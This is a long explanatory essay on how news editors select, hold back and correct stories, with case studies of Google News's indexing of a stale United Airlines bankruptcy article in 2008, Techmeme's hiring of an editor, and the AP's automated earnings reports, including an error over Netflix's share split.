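Libel suits were uncommon, but Tuchman found that editors feared them because a suit could cost a lot of money, damage the paper's reputation and take staff away to testify. The desk therefore did much of the legal reading itself, as with the landlord. Larger organisations also had lawyers read risky stories before publication, and they had to consider what the paper could prove in court, which might be less than the reporter knew. In the United States the risk fell after 1964, when the Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times v. Sullivan* that a public official suing over his official conduct had to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

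Lawyers advised on whether to publish a story, but someone else made the decision. In 1971 the *New York Times* obtained the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The paper's outside law firm warned against publishing it, while its general counsel, James Goodale, argued that the First Amendment protected publication. The publisher, Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, weighed the threat of prosecution against the public importance of the documents and told his editors to print. The government won a temporary halt to publication, but the Supreme Court ruled for the paper at the end of June.

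### The page conference and late changes

At a page conference, section heads offered their best stories for the front page, and a senior editor decided which one led and which went inside. Gans compared the process to a market. Reporters sold stories to bureau chiefs or section heads, who sold them to top editors and producers, and each seller stressed whatever was most dramatic. He followed one television reporter to a press conference in Washington about hunger, where almost a dozen people spoke, including poor people who described hunger in their community. The reporter's producer accepted only a short film of Senator Robert Kennedy, whose part had been minor. The film was not chosen at the final selection that evening, so viewers saw nothing of the conference.

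Editors decided much outside their meetings. At the newsmagazines, they planned covers six to eight weeks ahead at a weekly conference but made no final decisions there. The top editor chose the current week's cover after a few quick conversations. He also considered staff morale when choosing the mix of stories, so he did not drop the same section more than three or four times in a row, and he gave each section at least one cover a year. Editors sometimes ran a minor story to make amends to a colleague whose earlier work they had killed.

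Editors also took their sense of how much space a story deserved from other news outlets. The buyers in Gans's market had already read the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* before anyone began selling them stories. A companion article by Breed (1955) on how newspapers became alike starts from the observation that newsmen with nothing else to do were usually reading a newspaper. Gans thought it made little difference who made the final choices, because everyone applied the same considerations. As one result, on a day in 1974 when Congress changed a pension law that affected millions of workers, all the news media gave much more room to the appointment of Nelson Rockefeller as vice-president.

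Editors could still change their choices after a programme had begun or a first edition had been printed. Television producers had 22 or 23 minutes to fill. They circulated their first list of stories at about four in the afternoon, usually revised it once or twice, and could still insert a film during a commercial break. In the last hour and a half, rank mattered less, and an associate producer might cut a story because everyone senior was busy. Newspapers could make changes in later editions. In May 1982 the London tabloid the *Sun* reported the torpedoing of an Argentine cruiser, the *General Belgrano*, under the headline "Gotcha". As reports suggested that many sailors had died, the editor, Kelvin MacKenzie, replaced it in later editions with a question about how many had drowned.

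### Stories that editors held back

On 4 July 1956 a kidnapper took a month-old baby, Peter Weinberger, from his home on Long Island, New York, and left a note demanding $2,000. The police asked newspapers not to report the kidnapping until the family had tried to pay. Editors had to weigh the child's safety against the public's interest in knowing that a kidnapper was at large, and against the risk that a rival would print the story first. The New York *Daily News* put the story on its front page, and reporters crowded into the neighbourhood. The kidnapper, Angelo LaMarca, later confessed that he had gone to the meeting place with the baby alive in his car, but drove away because the police and reporters frightened him. He abandoned the child, who died. The police alone might have scared him off, so it is uncertain whether silence would have saved the baby.

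In London in 1975 the police commissioner, Sir Robert Mark, persuaded the national press and broadcasters not to report that a gang was holding a teenager, Aloi Kaloghirou, for ransom. They withheld the story for more than a week, until she was free. The decision was much easier for editors than it had been in New York because their rivals were withholding the story too.

Editors also limited coverage by following standing rules. Suicides on Vienna's subway rose sharply in the mid-1980s, and the city's papers covered them dramatically. In 1987 an Austrian suicide-prevention association issued guidelines asking journalists to keep such reports short or leave them out. Any report that ran was to stay off the front page, with no photograph, no details of the method, no romantic explanation and no mention of suicide in the headline. Editors chose to follow the guidelines, weighing the public's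 interest in conspicuous deaths against the danger that coverage would lead other people to copy them. The psychiatrists Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck reported that suicides and attempts on the subway fell by more than 80 per cent between the first and second halves of 1987 and stayed low. The numbers are small and other causes may have contributed, but the fall came when the coverage changed.

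At the organisations Gans studied, executives set rules during the urban disturbances of the 1960s so that cameras would not encourage more disorder or looting. Top editors also consulted the executives about profanity, sacrilege and nudity. Sometimes a single reporter could keep a story out of print. In 1969 one told his magazine that several governments were paying large sums to King Hussein of Jordan for his personal use, but warned that printing this would expose his source. The public learned of the payments in 1977.

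### Policy that nobody stated

Breed's reporters also described papers holding back news because of policy, which he defined as a paper's fairly consistent slant on certain subjects, mainly politics, business and labour. Editors slanted the news by leaving things out, choosing some stories over others, or putting an unwelcome one on an inside page, and almost never by lying. Slanting broke the profession's own code, so no executive wanted to order it openly, and many reporters told Breed that nobody had ever told them how to slant a story. Yet all but the newest knew the policy, which they said they had learned "by osmosis".

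Reporters learned their paper's policy by reading the paper and noticing what editors cut from their stories. One reporter followed a union's preparations for a strike until his boss said something about it, and the paper then covered them less. Another wrote a series on hotels that discriminated against Jews, but his boss called him in and did not like it, and the series never ran. Stories that went against policy rarely reached the desk. When one did, an editor changed it and gave lack of time or space as the reason. This makes it more likely that some of Mr. Gates's "no space" notes hid other motives.

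Many reporters disagreed with the policy they followed. Breed asked 72 reporters, of whom 42 were more liberal than their publisher's policy, 27 held similar views and 3 were more conservative. One editor had fired two men in 12 years and another four in 15, so fear of dismissal was a weaker reason for obeying than it might seem. Reporters also obeyed because they liked the work and their colleagues, respected the older men and wanted promotion, and because getting the day's news left little time for arguments about fairness.

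Reporters had some room to resist their paper's policy. They knew facts that their editors didn't, and they chose whom to interview and which quotations to use. A reporter could also pass a story to a friend on another paper, then tell his own editor that it had become too big to ignore. Breed didn't choose his papers at random, and he stressed that much news had nothing to do with policy. His account is strongest on the subjects owners cared about most.

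### Corrections

A reader who found a mistake could write to the editor, who might print a correction, often in small type and some days later. From the late 1960s, some American papers began handling complaints and corrections more systematically. In 1967 the *Courier-Journal* in Louisville, Kentucky, appointed the country's first newspaper ombudsman, an employee who takes up readers' complaints. In the early 1970s the *New York Times* began printing its corrections in a regular place.

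Newspapers usually examined their own editing most thoroughly after a scandal. In 1980 the *Washington Post* published Janet Cooke's story about an eight-year-old heroin addict, which won a Pulitzer Prize the next April. Cooke then admitted that she had invented the boy. The paper returned the prize, and its ombudsman, Bill Green, published a long account of how the story had got past its editors. They had let Cooke keep the family's identity secret to protect her source and had not insisted on knowing it themselves, which prevented them from verifying the story. In September 2000 the *New York Times* published an unusually long note about its coverage of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory whom the government had suspected of spying for China. The note defended most of the reporting but acknowledged that the paper should have done more to test the case against him.

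Corrections work best for mistakes that somebody can point to, and correction columns don't cover stories that editors should have run. Research on accuracy has a similar limit. *Accuracy in Journalism* reports that many studies count the errors that an article's own sources report, so people the paper never interviewed are not asked.

### Which events and whose views

A 1965 study of foreign news by the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed twelve factors that help an event become news. An event that fits between one day's paper and the next has an advantage, so the opening of a dam makes news while its construction does not. It also helps if the event is large, clear in meaning, culturally close to the reader, or surprising in a way that still fits what people expect. A story already in the news tends to stay there, and editors may choose an event to balance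 the day's mix. The last four factors favour powerful nations, powerful people, events that can be told through individuals, and bad news.

Galtung and Ruge argued that an event weak on one factor has to make up for it on others. A poor and distant country therefore tends to appear in the news when something sudden and terrible happens there, or when its ruler does something dramatic. Each person who handles the report then stresses whatever made it newsworthy, so the exaggeration grows at each step. If they were right, careful editors could together produce a picture of the world that none of them intended. Their evidence came from Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Since all three had already become news, the study is better evidence of how papers treated such events than of how they missed others.

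Criticism of how the press treated Black Americans was more direct. After the urban disorders of 1967, President Johnson appointed a commission under Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois. The commission concluded in 1968 that news organisations had on the whole tried to give a balanced account but had exaggerated the scale of the violence. Early newspaper estimates put the damage in Detroit at between $200 million and $500 million, but a later figure was about $45 million. In Tampa, both national wire services reported that rioters had killed a deputy sheriff. About half an hour later, reporters learned that he had died of a heart attack.

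The commission's larger charge was that the press had failed to explain the conditions behind the disorders. It wrote that the press had looked at the world "with white men's eyes". Black people held fewer than 5 per cent of editorial jobs and fewer than 1 per cent of posts as editors or supervisors, and most of those editors and supervisors worked for Black-owned organisations. Editors had failed at selection, verification and proportion, and they could not easily have noticed this from inside the newsroom because they compared their pages with those of other papers, whose staffs were much like their own.

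Gans counted who appeared in domestic news, leaving out news of the Vietnam War. People who were already well known, most of them officials, took up between 70 and 85 per cent of it, and ordinary people about a fifth. Ordinary people appeared mainly as protesters, victims or lawbreakers. In 1967 Black people took up 58 per cent of the *Newsweek* columns about unknown people and 12 per cent of those about well-known ones. Between 1969 and 1971 the magazine ran one brief story about Black poverty unconnected to the disturbances. In July 1976 the *New York Times* reported that few Black Americans felt inspired by the country's bicentennial. The story ran four days after the celebrations, on page 62, among the shipping and weather news.

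Officials also supplied many of the quotations. In *Newsweek*'s war stories of 1967, generals supplied 17 per cent of the quotations and other officers 33 per cent. Enlisted men, who were generally less optimistic about the war, supplied 13 per cent, partly because the army made them hard to interview. Gans stressed that journalists, short of time and staff, depended on people who had both a reason to talk and a steady supply of news. Unlike a poor family, the president met both conditions every day. Reporters were also reluctant to go into poor neighbourhoods.

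### Judgment, habit and prejudice

One rough test of judgment is whether different facts would have changed the decision. The editor who phoned the unheated building would presumably have rewritten the story if he had learned there was a man at the boiler. Printing a claim next to its denial was more of a habit, since reporters did it whichever side was right. The choice between "arrived" and "turned up" depended on who was travelling, which makes it look like prejudice, even if the writer never noticed.

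Tuchman found that editors used common sense to decide whether a statement could be a fact. In 1945 John F. Kennedy, reporting from Britain for the Hearst news service, correctly predicted that Winston Churchill's party would lose the election, and got a furious message from his employers, who thought the idea was crazy. In 1968 an editor at Tuchman's paper cut a senior political reporter's statement that President Johnson had come out of the New Hampshire primary badly. The reporter had bet the editor that Johnson would not run again, but the editor believed that politicians love power and thought this was wishful thinking. Johnson withdrew that March. This scepticism must also have stopped many foolish forecasts, but Tuchman did not count them.

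Editors on her daily also rejected an interview with a father who expected the police to charge him with neglect over his daughter's death from cystic fibrosis and had come to the newsroom to protest his innocence. They had a good factual reason, since the story did not mention whether the girl had been under a doctor's care. Their weaker reason was that the police had refused to discuss the man, which they took to mean that charges were coming and that something must be wrong. That inference rested on their trust in the police, whom they dealt with every day.

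An editor who obeys a publisher may share neither the publisher's view nor the prejudice behind it. Breed found that both executives and reporters said anyone on the staff was free to start his own stories, though few did because they were overworked and got little reward for it. One staff member who did worked on a conventional daily just north of the Mason-Dixon line, the traditional border of the American South. In his own time he kept producing carefully documented stories about Black residents and race relations, on which the paper had no policy. His boss disagreed with the idea and told him so, but defended his right to publish the stories.

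## Google News and the false United Airlines bankruptcy, 2002–2008

The wire editors whom Gieber watched mostly followed the AP's view of what mattered, and the editors whom Gans studied had read the *New York Times* before anyone offered them a story. Google News, which opened in September 2002, automated this reliance on other editors' judgment. It gathered headlines and links from thousands of other publishers' websites onto one page. *Google News smarter than ever* (Holovaty, 2002) quoted Google's assurance that there were "no human editors at Google selecting or grouping the headlines".

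### Polling the world's editors

Krishna Bharat, a research scientist at Google, came up with the idea for Google News. In *Krishna Bharat*, an interview in Riptide's oral history of digital journalism, he recalled that in 2001 a Google search for "Bush" tended to return an old article that many sites linked to, or a long one that repeated the name, rather than the story editors thought most important that day. When the attacks of 11 September left him stranded at a conference in New Orleans, he found it exhausting to follow one story from site to site. He reasoned that if a computer could collect every article about the same event, readers could compare them, and the number of articles would show how much editors cared about the event. It was impossible to ask every editor in the world every few minutes, so he would infer their opinions from what they published. Bharat called this measure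 "aggregate editorial interest".

He had a prototype with 150 sources by November 2001. *Google wants to be part of journalism's future* (Din, 2002) reported that by the launch the software visited 4,000 sites every fifteen minutes and took in 100,000 articles a day. It grouped articles by comparing their full text, not just their headlines. It then ranked the groups by signs such as the number of new articles, whether they were original or copied from a wire service, and how prominently publishers had placed them. A booklet that Google gave to journalists in about 2007, described in *Google Inc*, gave an example in which the software ranked 200 articles about United Nations talks with Burma above two about a sumo match in Japan.

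The software also chose which article in each group to show first. It favoured recent articles and trusted or local sources, but if many readers skipped the top link and opened the third, the third could rise. Google's patent application, *Systems and methods for improving the ranking of news articles* (2005), lists more than a dozen possible measures of a source's quality, including the average length of its articles, the size of its staff (estimated by counting bylines), its number of bureaus, and how often it named a person or place that no earlier article in the group had mentioned. Another measure would treat the publication time of the earliest article in a group as the time of the event and give later articles lower scores. Search Engine Watch's *Google News Patent & What May (Or May Not) Be Happening* (2005) cautioned that Google had filed the application 18 months earlier and might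 have been using all of these ideas or none.

Google's software compared news outlets' stories using the publisher, the time of publication and readers' clicks, but none of these signals measured whether one reporter had better evidence than another. The early results were odd. Holovaty wondered why Google treated a newspaper in Austin, Texas, as the authority on a remark by the artist Damien Hirst. Martin Nisenholtz, who had run digital operations at the *New York Times*, told Bharat that stories about New York used to appear with a paper from Hawaii or California on top. Bharat agreed that this was a mistake. The outlet with the best account had often published it 18 hours earlier, but the software ranked it below one that had published five minutes ago, which to some extent rewarded copying.

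Selection was only partly automatic. People at Google chose which sites the software would visit, about 10,000 by 2006, and Press Gazette's *Google News inventor defends aggregator site* (2006) pointed out that this meant deciding what counted as news. Google kept the list secret. It included press releases in search results, and it removed some American sites for hate speech while keeping announcements from the far-right British National Party. The software then gave more prominence to stories with larger groups of articles and left verification to the publishers. It judged timeliness only by the date attached to each article, so a wrong date could make an old story appear new.

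### A link in a "most viewed" box

United Airlines' parent company, UAL, filed for bankruptcy in December 2002 and came out of it in February 2006. The *Chicago Tribune* reported the filing on 10 December 2002, and the article remained in the online database of a sister paper in Florida, the *Sun-Sentinel*. Its page there had no publication date but showed the current date at the top, under the newspaper's logo.

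Somebody opened the article at one in the morning Eastern time on Sunday 7 September 2008. According to Tribune Company's *Tribune Press Release* (2008), traffic was so low at that hour that this single visit probably put a link to the article in the business page's "Popular Stories Business: Most Viewed" box. Google's crawler, the program that fetches pages for its index, copied the business page at 1.17 and found no such link. It returned at 1.36, found the link and followed it nineteen seconds later. Cohen (2008), the product manager for Google News, explained in *Update on United Airlines story* that the article had no dateline, so the software relied on the date at the top of the page and indexed the article as new. The first reader arrived from Google News three minutes after the crawler followed the link.

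Bharat's design relied on publishers' pages to show what editors had decided. A new link on a business page normally meant that an editor had put a story there, but a program had placed this one because of a single reader, and Google treated it as an editor's choice. The box of popular stories also had no age limit. A busier site would have needed many readers to push up an old article, and a print editor filling a similar panel would presumably have noticed that United was not bankrupt.

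Google's main defence against such errors seems to have worked. Cohen said the article never appeared on the headlines pages, where ranking depended on how many publishers were covering a story, and no other publisher was reporting a new filing. But for the next 33 hours, anyone searching could have found a report of a major airline's bankruptcy that apparently only one regional newspaper had published.

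### Monday morning

Income Securities Advisors, a small Florida firm, published a newsletter about the bonds of troubled companies. One of its reporters regularly searched the web for bankruptcies that others had overlooked. On Monday 8 September the reporter typed "bankruptcy" and "2008" into Google, according to The Honolulu Advertiser (2008), and the United article came up first. Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008) reports the search as "united bankruptcy 2008", which would mean the reporter was already looking for United. Richard Lehmann, the newsletter's publisher, described the search as routine.

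The page looked current. It showed a 2008 date and, beside the article, a radar map of Hurricane Ike, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in MarketingProfs' *United Shares Plunge on Bad SEO* (2008). The article also referred to a filing on "Monday", and readers saw it on a Monday. Lehmann told the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008) that the page was dated 6 September, while Schaper (2008) reported that the firm insisted on 8 September. The dates probably differ because the newspaper's page showed the day on which it was opened, and it was still 6 September in California when Google's crawler arrived.

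The article also contained evidence of its age. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, notes that the article gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at about $12. Readers' comments below the article were dated 2002. The reporter could also have telephoned United. Instead, the reporter sent a one-line summary, with a link, to Bloomberg's terminals, a subscription computer service that traders use to follow prices and news. The summary said that United had filed for bankruptcy to cut costs.

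All times below are Eastern and come from the Federal Reserve study and CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008), a review of Bloomberg's part in the affair.

| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10.53 | The firm's summary goes out on Bloomberg terminals | $11.85 |
| 10.57 | The price begins to fall sharply | |
| 10.59 | Bloomberg's newsroom reports the fall, without a cause | |
| 11.00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
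| 11.03 | A headline citing the old article appears on the terminals | |
| 11.06 | Bloomberg's newsroom reports a United spokeswoman's denial | |
| 11.07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | about $8 |
| 11.29 | Bloomberg explains that the story dates from December 2002 | |
| 12.30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

Published accounts of that morning differ. The commonly cited 76 per cent fall is from Friday's close of $12.30 to the $3 low. From the price just before the summary went out, the fall was about 75 per cent. Some accounts put the halt at 11.08, and Carvalho and colleagues put the denial at 11.16. The later time may refer to a fuller report, since Out-Law (2008) described a Bloomberg story about the denial within 25 minutes of the first report. Out-Law also gave the closing price as $10.27, while the Federal Reserve study and the *Los Angeles Times* gave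 $10.92. Estimates of trading before the halt range from 15 million shares to Techdirt's 54 million, which may cover the whole day.

The price hit bottom three minutes before the 11.03 headline, so the firm's own summary, or other people's selling, must have started the panic. By the halt, which came only a minute or so after the first denial, the price had recovered more than half of its loss, so some traders had evidently decided that $3 was too low before any newsroom told them.

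Bloomberg's terminals carried material from outside firms, labelled as such, that Bloomberg's editors had not checked. Its rival Dow Jones told CJR that it sent out other firms' material on its wire only after its own journalists had edited it. Bloomberg's newsroom, however, got an answer from United and was the first to report that the bankruptcy story was wrong. A minute later it put out a mistaken headline citing the *Tribune* as saying that United had filed for bankruptcy, but trading had stopped a few seconds before that headline appeared.

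The newspaper's box and Google's index both failed at timing because neither separately checked how old the article was. Verification failed when the summary reached Bloomberg, because the reporter had passed the article on as established fact and nobody at Bloomberg was responsible for questioning it. The newsletter did have a person involved, but that person trusted the computer's date.

### Google and Tribune blame each other

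Nobody had reposted or altered the article, although United complained that the *Sun-Sentinel* had irresponsibly posted it "with the date changed". The logs show that the link was in the box before Google News sent its first reader. Tribune Company, which owned both newspapers, had at first suggested that Google drew readers to the story and so pushed it into the box. But Tribune's release of 9 September, copied to a pilots' forum by BoredwLife (2008) in *Tribune Findings on United Airlines Story From December 2002*, gave much the same sequence as Google. Tribune added that nobody who passed the story along seemed to have "bothered to read the story itself".

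The next day Tribune Company blamed Google's crawler for failing to distinguish breaking news from frequently viewed stories, and said it had asked Google months earlier to stop crawling its newspapers' sites for Google News. Bharat told Riptide that any publisher could leave Google News by changing one line in a file on its own site, so Tribune had a simpler remedy than asking Google. Talking Biz News' *Tribune, Google now agree on how United Airlines story appeared* (2008) summarised a report by Steve Myers of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. In that report, a representative of the newspaper's site conceded that the story was undated and claimed that none of the site's stories carried dates, but Myers found others that did.

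Tribune Company's one strong point was that its records showed Google's crawler had visited the same article at the same address several times, most recently on 2 and 3 September. Cohen replied that Google News had first fetched it on the night of the 7th. Both may be right if Google's web search and news systems collected the article separately and the news system did not use the web search system's records.

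Search Engine Land's *Google News & Indexing Old Stories As New* (2008) makes that explanation more plausible. About a week after the crash, the blogger Michael Gray noticed that Google News was still presenting old articles as new. It had dated one *New York Times* blog post 14 September 2008, although the post was from August 2007 and was clearly dated under its headline. Google's own archive search had the correct date, but its news index did not use it. The missing date on the United page therefore explains only part of the failure.

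Newsrooms run by people made the same kind of mistake. CJR's *Everything Old Is New Again* (2008) collected several cases. In November 2008 the AP reported that IBM had cut 60,000 jobs in July, but the cuts dated from July 1993. A newspaper in Lubbock, Texas, reprinted year-old obituaries. Both organisations published corrections, and the newspaper expressed regret for any renewed grief among the families. Automated programs would later write news stories about earthquakes that were years old.

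### How long the price stayed low

Nasdaq let every trade between 10.55 and 11.08 stand and allowed no appeal, so anyone who had sold at $3 took the loss. The effect on everyone else is harder to measure, because airline shares were moving for other reasons that week, the last trading week before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Carvalho and colleagues therefore estimated what United's shares would have been worth without the false report.

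They assumed that the return on United's shares depended on three other returns, each measured above a risk-free interest rate:

*r*(United) − *r* = *c* + β₁(*r*(market) − *r*) + β₂(*r*(airlines) − *r*) + β₃(*r*(oil) − *r*) + *e*

Here *r* is the risk-free rate, *c* is a constant, each β measures how strongly United's shares moved with the stock market, other airlines or the price of oil, and *e* is the part of the return the model does not explain. They estimated the βs from price movements over each fifteen minutes of trading between March and 5 September 2008. The model explained about 40 per cent of the variation in United's returns. They then used the movements of the market, other airlines and oil after the false report to predict United's share price, and compared the prediction with the real price.

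After three trading sessions, United's shares were still more than two standard deviations below the prediction, a gap that ordinary fluctuations would rarely produce. They came within one standard deviation on the sixth session and matched the prediction on the seventh. On the morning the false story spread, four other US airlines fell 26 to 32 per cent at their lowest, and they ended the day down 2.5 to 5.3 per cent. At the lowest point, the five companies together had lost about $3.5 billion in market value.

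This was one company in a very unusual month, and a model that leaves 60 per cent of the variation unexplained could have missed something else that was weighing on United. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench tested several explanations, including a shortage of buyers and sellers after the scare, investors' new doubts about information on United, and the banking crisis, but none fitted the data. Their 2011 summary, *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise*, left the question open. The correction was prompt, clear and widely reported, but the share price still took about a week to recover.

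The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading, began looking into the episode. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Bungling of old United Airlines bankruptcy story prompts debate* (2008), summarising a *New York Times* report, called a libel suit against Tribune Company unlikely. Google removed the article from its news index after someone notified it of the error. It kept its basic method, and years later still described its approach as using technology to reflect the news while leaving editorial decisions to publishers.

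### Techmeme hires an editor

Techmeme, a much smaller aggregator of technology news, had also relied on software to choose its headlines. On 3 December 2008 its founder announced in *Guess what?* (Rivera, 2008) that he had hired a journalist, Megan McCarthy, to edit the page by hand. As an example of software's mistakes, he cited WeSmirch, a celebrity news site he also ran, which had featured the hospitalisation of the model Anna Nicole Smith after doctors had declared her dead. He also complained that software grouped unrelated stories together and was sometimes slow to surface breaking news, but he did not mention United.

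Rivera had wanted to combine software with editing since 2005, but he put it off because improving the software was at first the quicker way to improve the page. By 2008 the software had matured, and he thought editing could now help more. McCarthy's job was to remove stale stories, speed up important ones and fix how stories were grouped, all of which are matters of timing, selection and comparison. Rivera didn't suggest that she would check whether the stories were true. By his rough estimate, the software still made at least a thousand adjustments for every one of hers.

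CBS News' *Techmeme Gets it Right* quoted Michael Arrington, who ran the rival site TechCrunch, as conceding that an editor could improve the results but objecting that hiring one "completely destroys the objective nature of TechMeme". Rivera had already argued that news judgment is bias by definition, and that Techmeme had always been biased because people built it. He jokingly called McCarthy the site's new scapegoat and invited unhappy writers to resent her. He also set up an address for complaints and warned that he would read them all but answer almost none. Silicon Valley Watcher's *The Death of the Search Algorithm* later reported that Techmeme had six editors.

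### Could readers have caught it?

Some scholars thought the web needed less editing of this kind because readers could do it themselves. In *Gatewatching, Not Gatekeeping* (2003), the media scholar Axel Bruns argued that newspapers and broadcasters needed gatekeepers because they had limited space, whereas a website could always add another page. Online, people could instead watch what others published and direct readers to the best of it, which he called gatewatching. Gatewatchers would publicise sources rather than turn them into finished stories as editors did. News would travel faster, and readers could open the original and judge it for themselves.

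Bruns's main example was Slashdot, a technology site where users submitted links and rated one another's contributions. Its staff of eight received about 500 submissions a day, and commenters quickly corrected errors in the articles it linked to. Bruns admitted that misinformation in a source would reach the reader, though a gatewatcher's comments could soften the effect, and that the method required more of readers, who became their own gatekeepers.

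The United case met several of his conditions. The Florida reporter acted much like a gatewatcher, searching other people's publications and passing on a summary with a link. Traders could open the article and find the 2002 comments. But they had about seven minutes between the summary and the bottom of the market, and an incentive to sell before others did. Readers were under no such pressure on Sunday, when growing numbers of them reached the article through Google News, yet none of the published accounts mentions a reader who persuaded Google or the newspaper to take it down.

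The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, presented the affair as a lesson in the influence that groups of readers now had over information, since a list of popular stories had set it off. But only one reader seems to have put the story on the list, and a click counts the same whether a reader believes an article, doubts it or opens it by mistake. The "most viewed" box was a poor example of what Bruns had proposed because, unlike Slashdot, it gave readers no way to mark a bad contribution down.

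Gatewatching worked better after the crash. Techdirt had pieced together most of the chain by that evening, and Gray found the *New York Times* example within about a week. Bruns (2022) wrote in *Gatewatching and News Curation* that the quality of the result depends on the knowledge and diversity of the people taking part, and that gatewatchers rarely break new stories and rely on news organisations for their material. On the morning of 8 September, the missing material was a statement from United, which Bloomberg's reporters got by asking the airline.

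## News stories written from data, 2014–2017

Unlike Google News and Techmeme, which arranged stories that people had written, some software wrote stories itself from data such as company accounts, match results or seismograph readings. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) traces the method back almost half a century, to a weather program that chose among about eighty prewritten phrases. Bloomberg and Thomson Reuters used a similar method to send traders alerts, inserting figures from press releases into fixed sentences. Automated news writing drew wide public attention in July 2014, when the AP began automating its reports on company earnings.

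### From a row of figures to a story

Diakopoulos (2019), in *Automated Content Production*, describes how software writes a story in three stages. It first plans the story, choosing the facts, their order and sometimes an angle, such as "came out of a slump" for a football team. It then picks words and phrases, and finally makes them agree grammatically. People write the rules for all three stages, but most of the editorial choices are in the first two.

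In an invented case, Marlow Pumps of Toledo, Ohio, publishes its second-quarter results. A data supplier sends a row of figures: net income of $8.4 million, 40 million shares, revenue of $96 million, and share prices of $25 in January and $28 today. The row also holds analysts' average forecasts, which were 18 cents of profit per share and $97 million of revenue. The software divides income by shares to get a profit of 21 cents a share, then works out how far each result is from its forecast:

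surprise = (actual − forecast) / forecast

| Figures | Result | Rule an editor wrote beforehand | Words chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of 21 cents, forecast 18 | +16.7% | More than 15% above | "easily tops" |
| Revenue of $96 million, forecast $97 million | −1.0% | Within 2% either way | "in line with" |
| Share price of $28, January price $25 | +12% | Any rise | "have climbed" |

Profit has the larger surprise, so the story leads with it, under the headline "Marlow Pumps easily tops 2Q forecasts". Before publishing, the software checks that the row has no missing values and that the company is big enough to cover. Marlow has 40 million shares at $28 each, which makes it worth $1.12 billion, well above the $75 million minimum that the AP used when it widened its coverage in 2015. The software then publishes the story without anyone reading it first.

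If analysts had forecast 19 cents, the surprise would have been 10.5 per cent and the headline would have lost its "easily". The problem is more serious if 5 of the 21 cents came from selling a warehouse. The pump business then earned only 16 cents, 11 per cent below the actual forecast, and the headline should read "misses". The software can get this right only if the row has a field for one-off gains, as the AP's data did. The AP's automated story about the snack maker Inventure Foods in October 2014 gave a profit of 15 cents a share, adjusted it to 11 cents, and reported that the company had missed a forecast of 13. But Lisa Gibbs, who ran the AP's business desk, named mergers and companies' own adjusted measures of profit as two of the biggest sources of trouble, according to Talking Biz News' *How automated earnings stories may miss the news*.

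### The AP's earnings reports

The AP explained why it was automating earnings stories in Colford's announcement, *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*. Its reporters were spending a lot of time crunching numbers and rewriting company announcements to produce about 300 earnings stories a quarter. Wordsmith, a program made by Automated Insights, could produce up to 4,400. Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge of business news, promised that no jobs would be lost and that reporters would have more time to explain what the figures meant. The AP had invested in Automated Insights, so it stood to gain if the program did well.

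Another reason was commercial. Most of the AP's customers were local news outlets, and during the cutbacks of the 2000s the AP had stopped covering many companies that mattered to their readers. Ferrara saw the automated stories as a way to keep those customers, not to bring in new revenue, according to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*. In Battle Creek, Michigan, where the cereal maker Kellogg has its headquarters, the local paper started from the AP's earnings story and had its reporters add what mattered to the town.

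For the first quarter, AP editors read every automated story before it went out. After that, most went out without an editor reading them, but AP staff still added their own reporting on 80 companies, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220.

Ferrara said that automation had cut the share of earnings stories with errors from about 7 per cent to about 1 per cent, mostly by eliminating typing mistakes and transposed digits. Philana Patterson, the editor who oversaw the business desk's corrections, agreed that the rate had fallen but declined to give figures. If Ferrara's figures are right, the number of faulty AP stories may still have risen, from about 21 a quarter (7 per cent of 300) to about 30 (1 per cent of 3,000).

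The AP's figure for time saved, 20 per cent, is also ambiguous. Nieman Reports describes it as a fifth of the whole business desk's time, and Columbia Journalism Review as a fifth of the time that earnings stories used to take, which would be much less. Gibbs gave the example of a reporter covering the Food and Drug Administration who was able to use the time to visit stem cell clinics and write about how little regulation they faced.

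### Trading in newly covered companies

The AP introduced the stories in stages from October 2014, which gave researchers a natural experiment. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu found that 57 per cent of the companies with automated stories had previously had no AP coverage, according to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016). They compared how trading around earnings announcements changed in companies that had just started to get stories and in companies that had not:

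effect = (change for newly covered companies) − (change for the others)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that moved the whole market that quarter. The researchers left out 210 very large companies that the AP had always covered by hand, because they had little in common with the rest.

Trading rose in the newly covered companies, and their shares became easier to buy and sell. IR Magazine's *Robo-journalism articles shine light on thousands of companies* put the average rise in volume at 38 per cent, and Talking Biz News reported deHaan as saying that it lasted three to four days. The AP helped with the study, but the staged introduction of the stories makes the result fairly convincing. The stories contained only public information, so they must have increased trading by reaching people who had not seen the original announcements, probably mostly small investors.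 The researchers found no evidence that share prices absorbed the earnings news any faster or slower.

### Netflix's split shares

Netflix (2015) announced on 23 June that it would split its stock seven for one, giving shareholders six extra shares for each one they held. When the shares began trading at the new price on 15 July, the price went from around $700 to around $98, although nobody had lost any money. Later that day the company reported a quarterly profit of $26.3 million, or 6 cents a share.

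The AP's automated story ran under the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". It compared earnings of 6 cents a share with a forecast of 32 cents, according to Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*. But the forecast was for shares before their seven-for-one split. One seventh of 32 cents is 4.6 cents, so Netflix had beaten it. Business Insider's *Humans* quoted a second false statement, that the shares had fallen 71 per cent since the beginning of the year. A 71 per cent fall to $98 implies a January price of about $338, which was also a price from before the split. One seventh of that is about $48, so the shares had roughly doubled.

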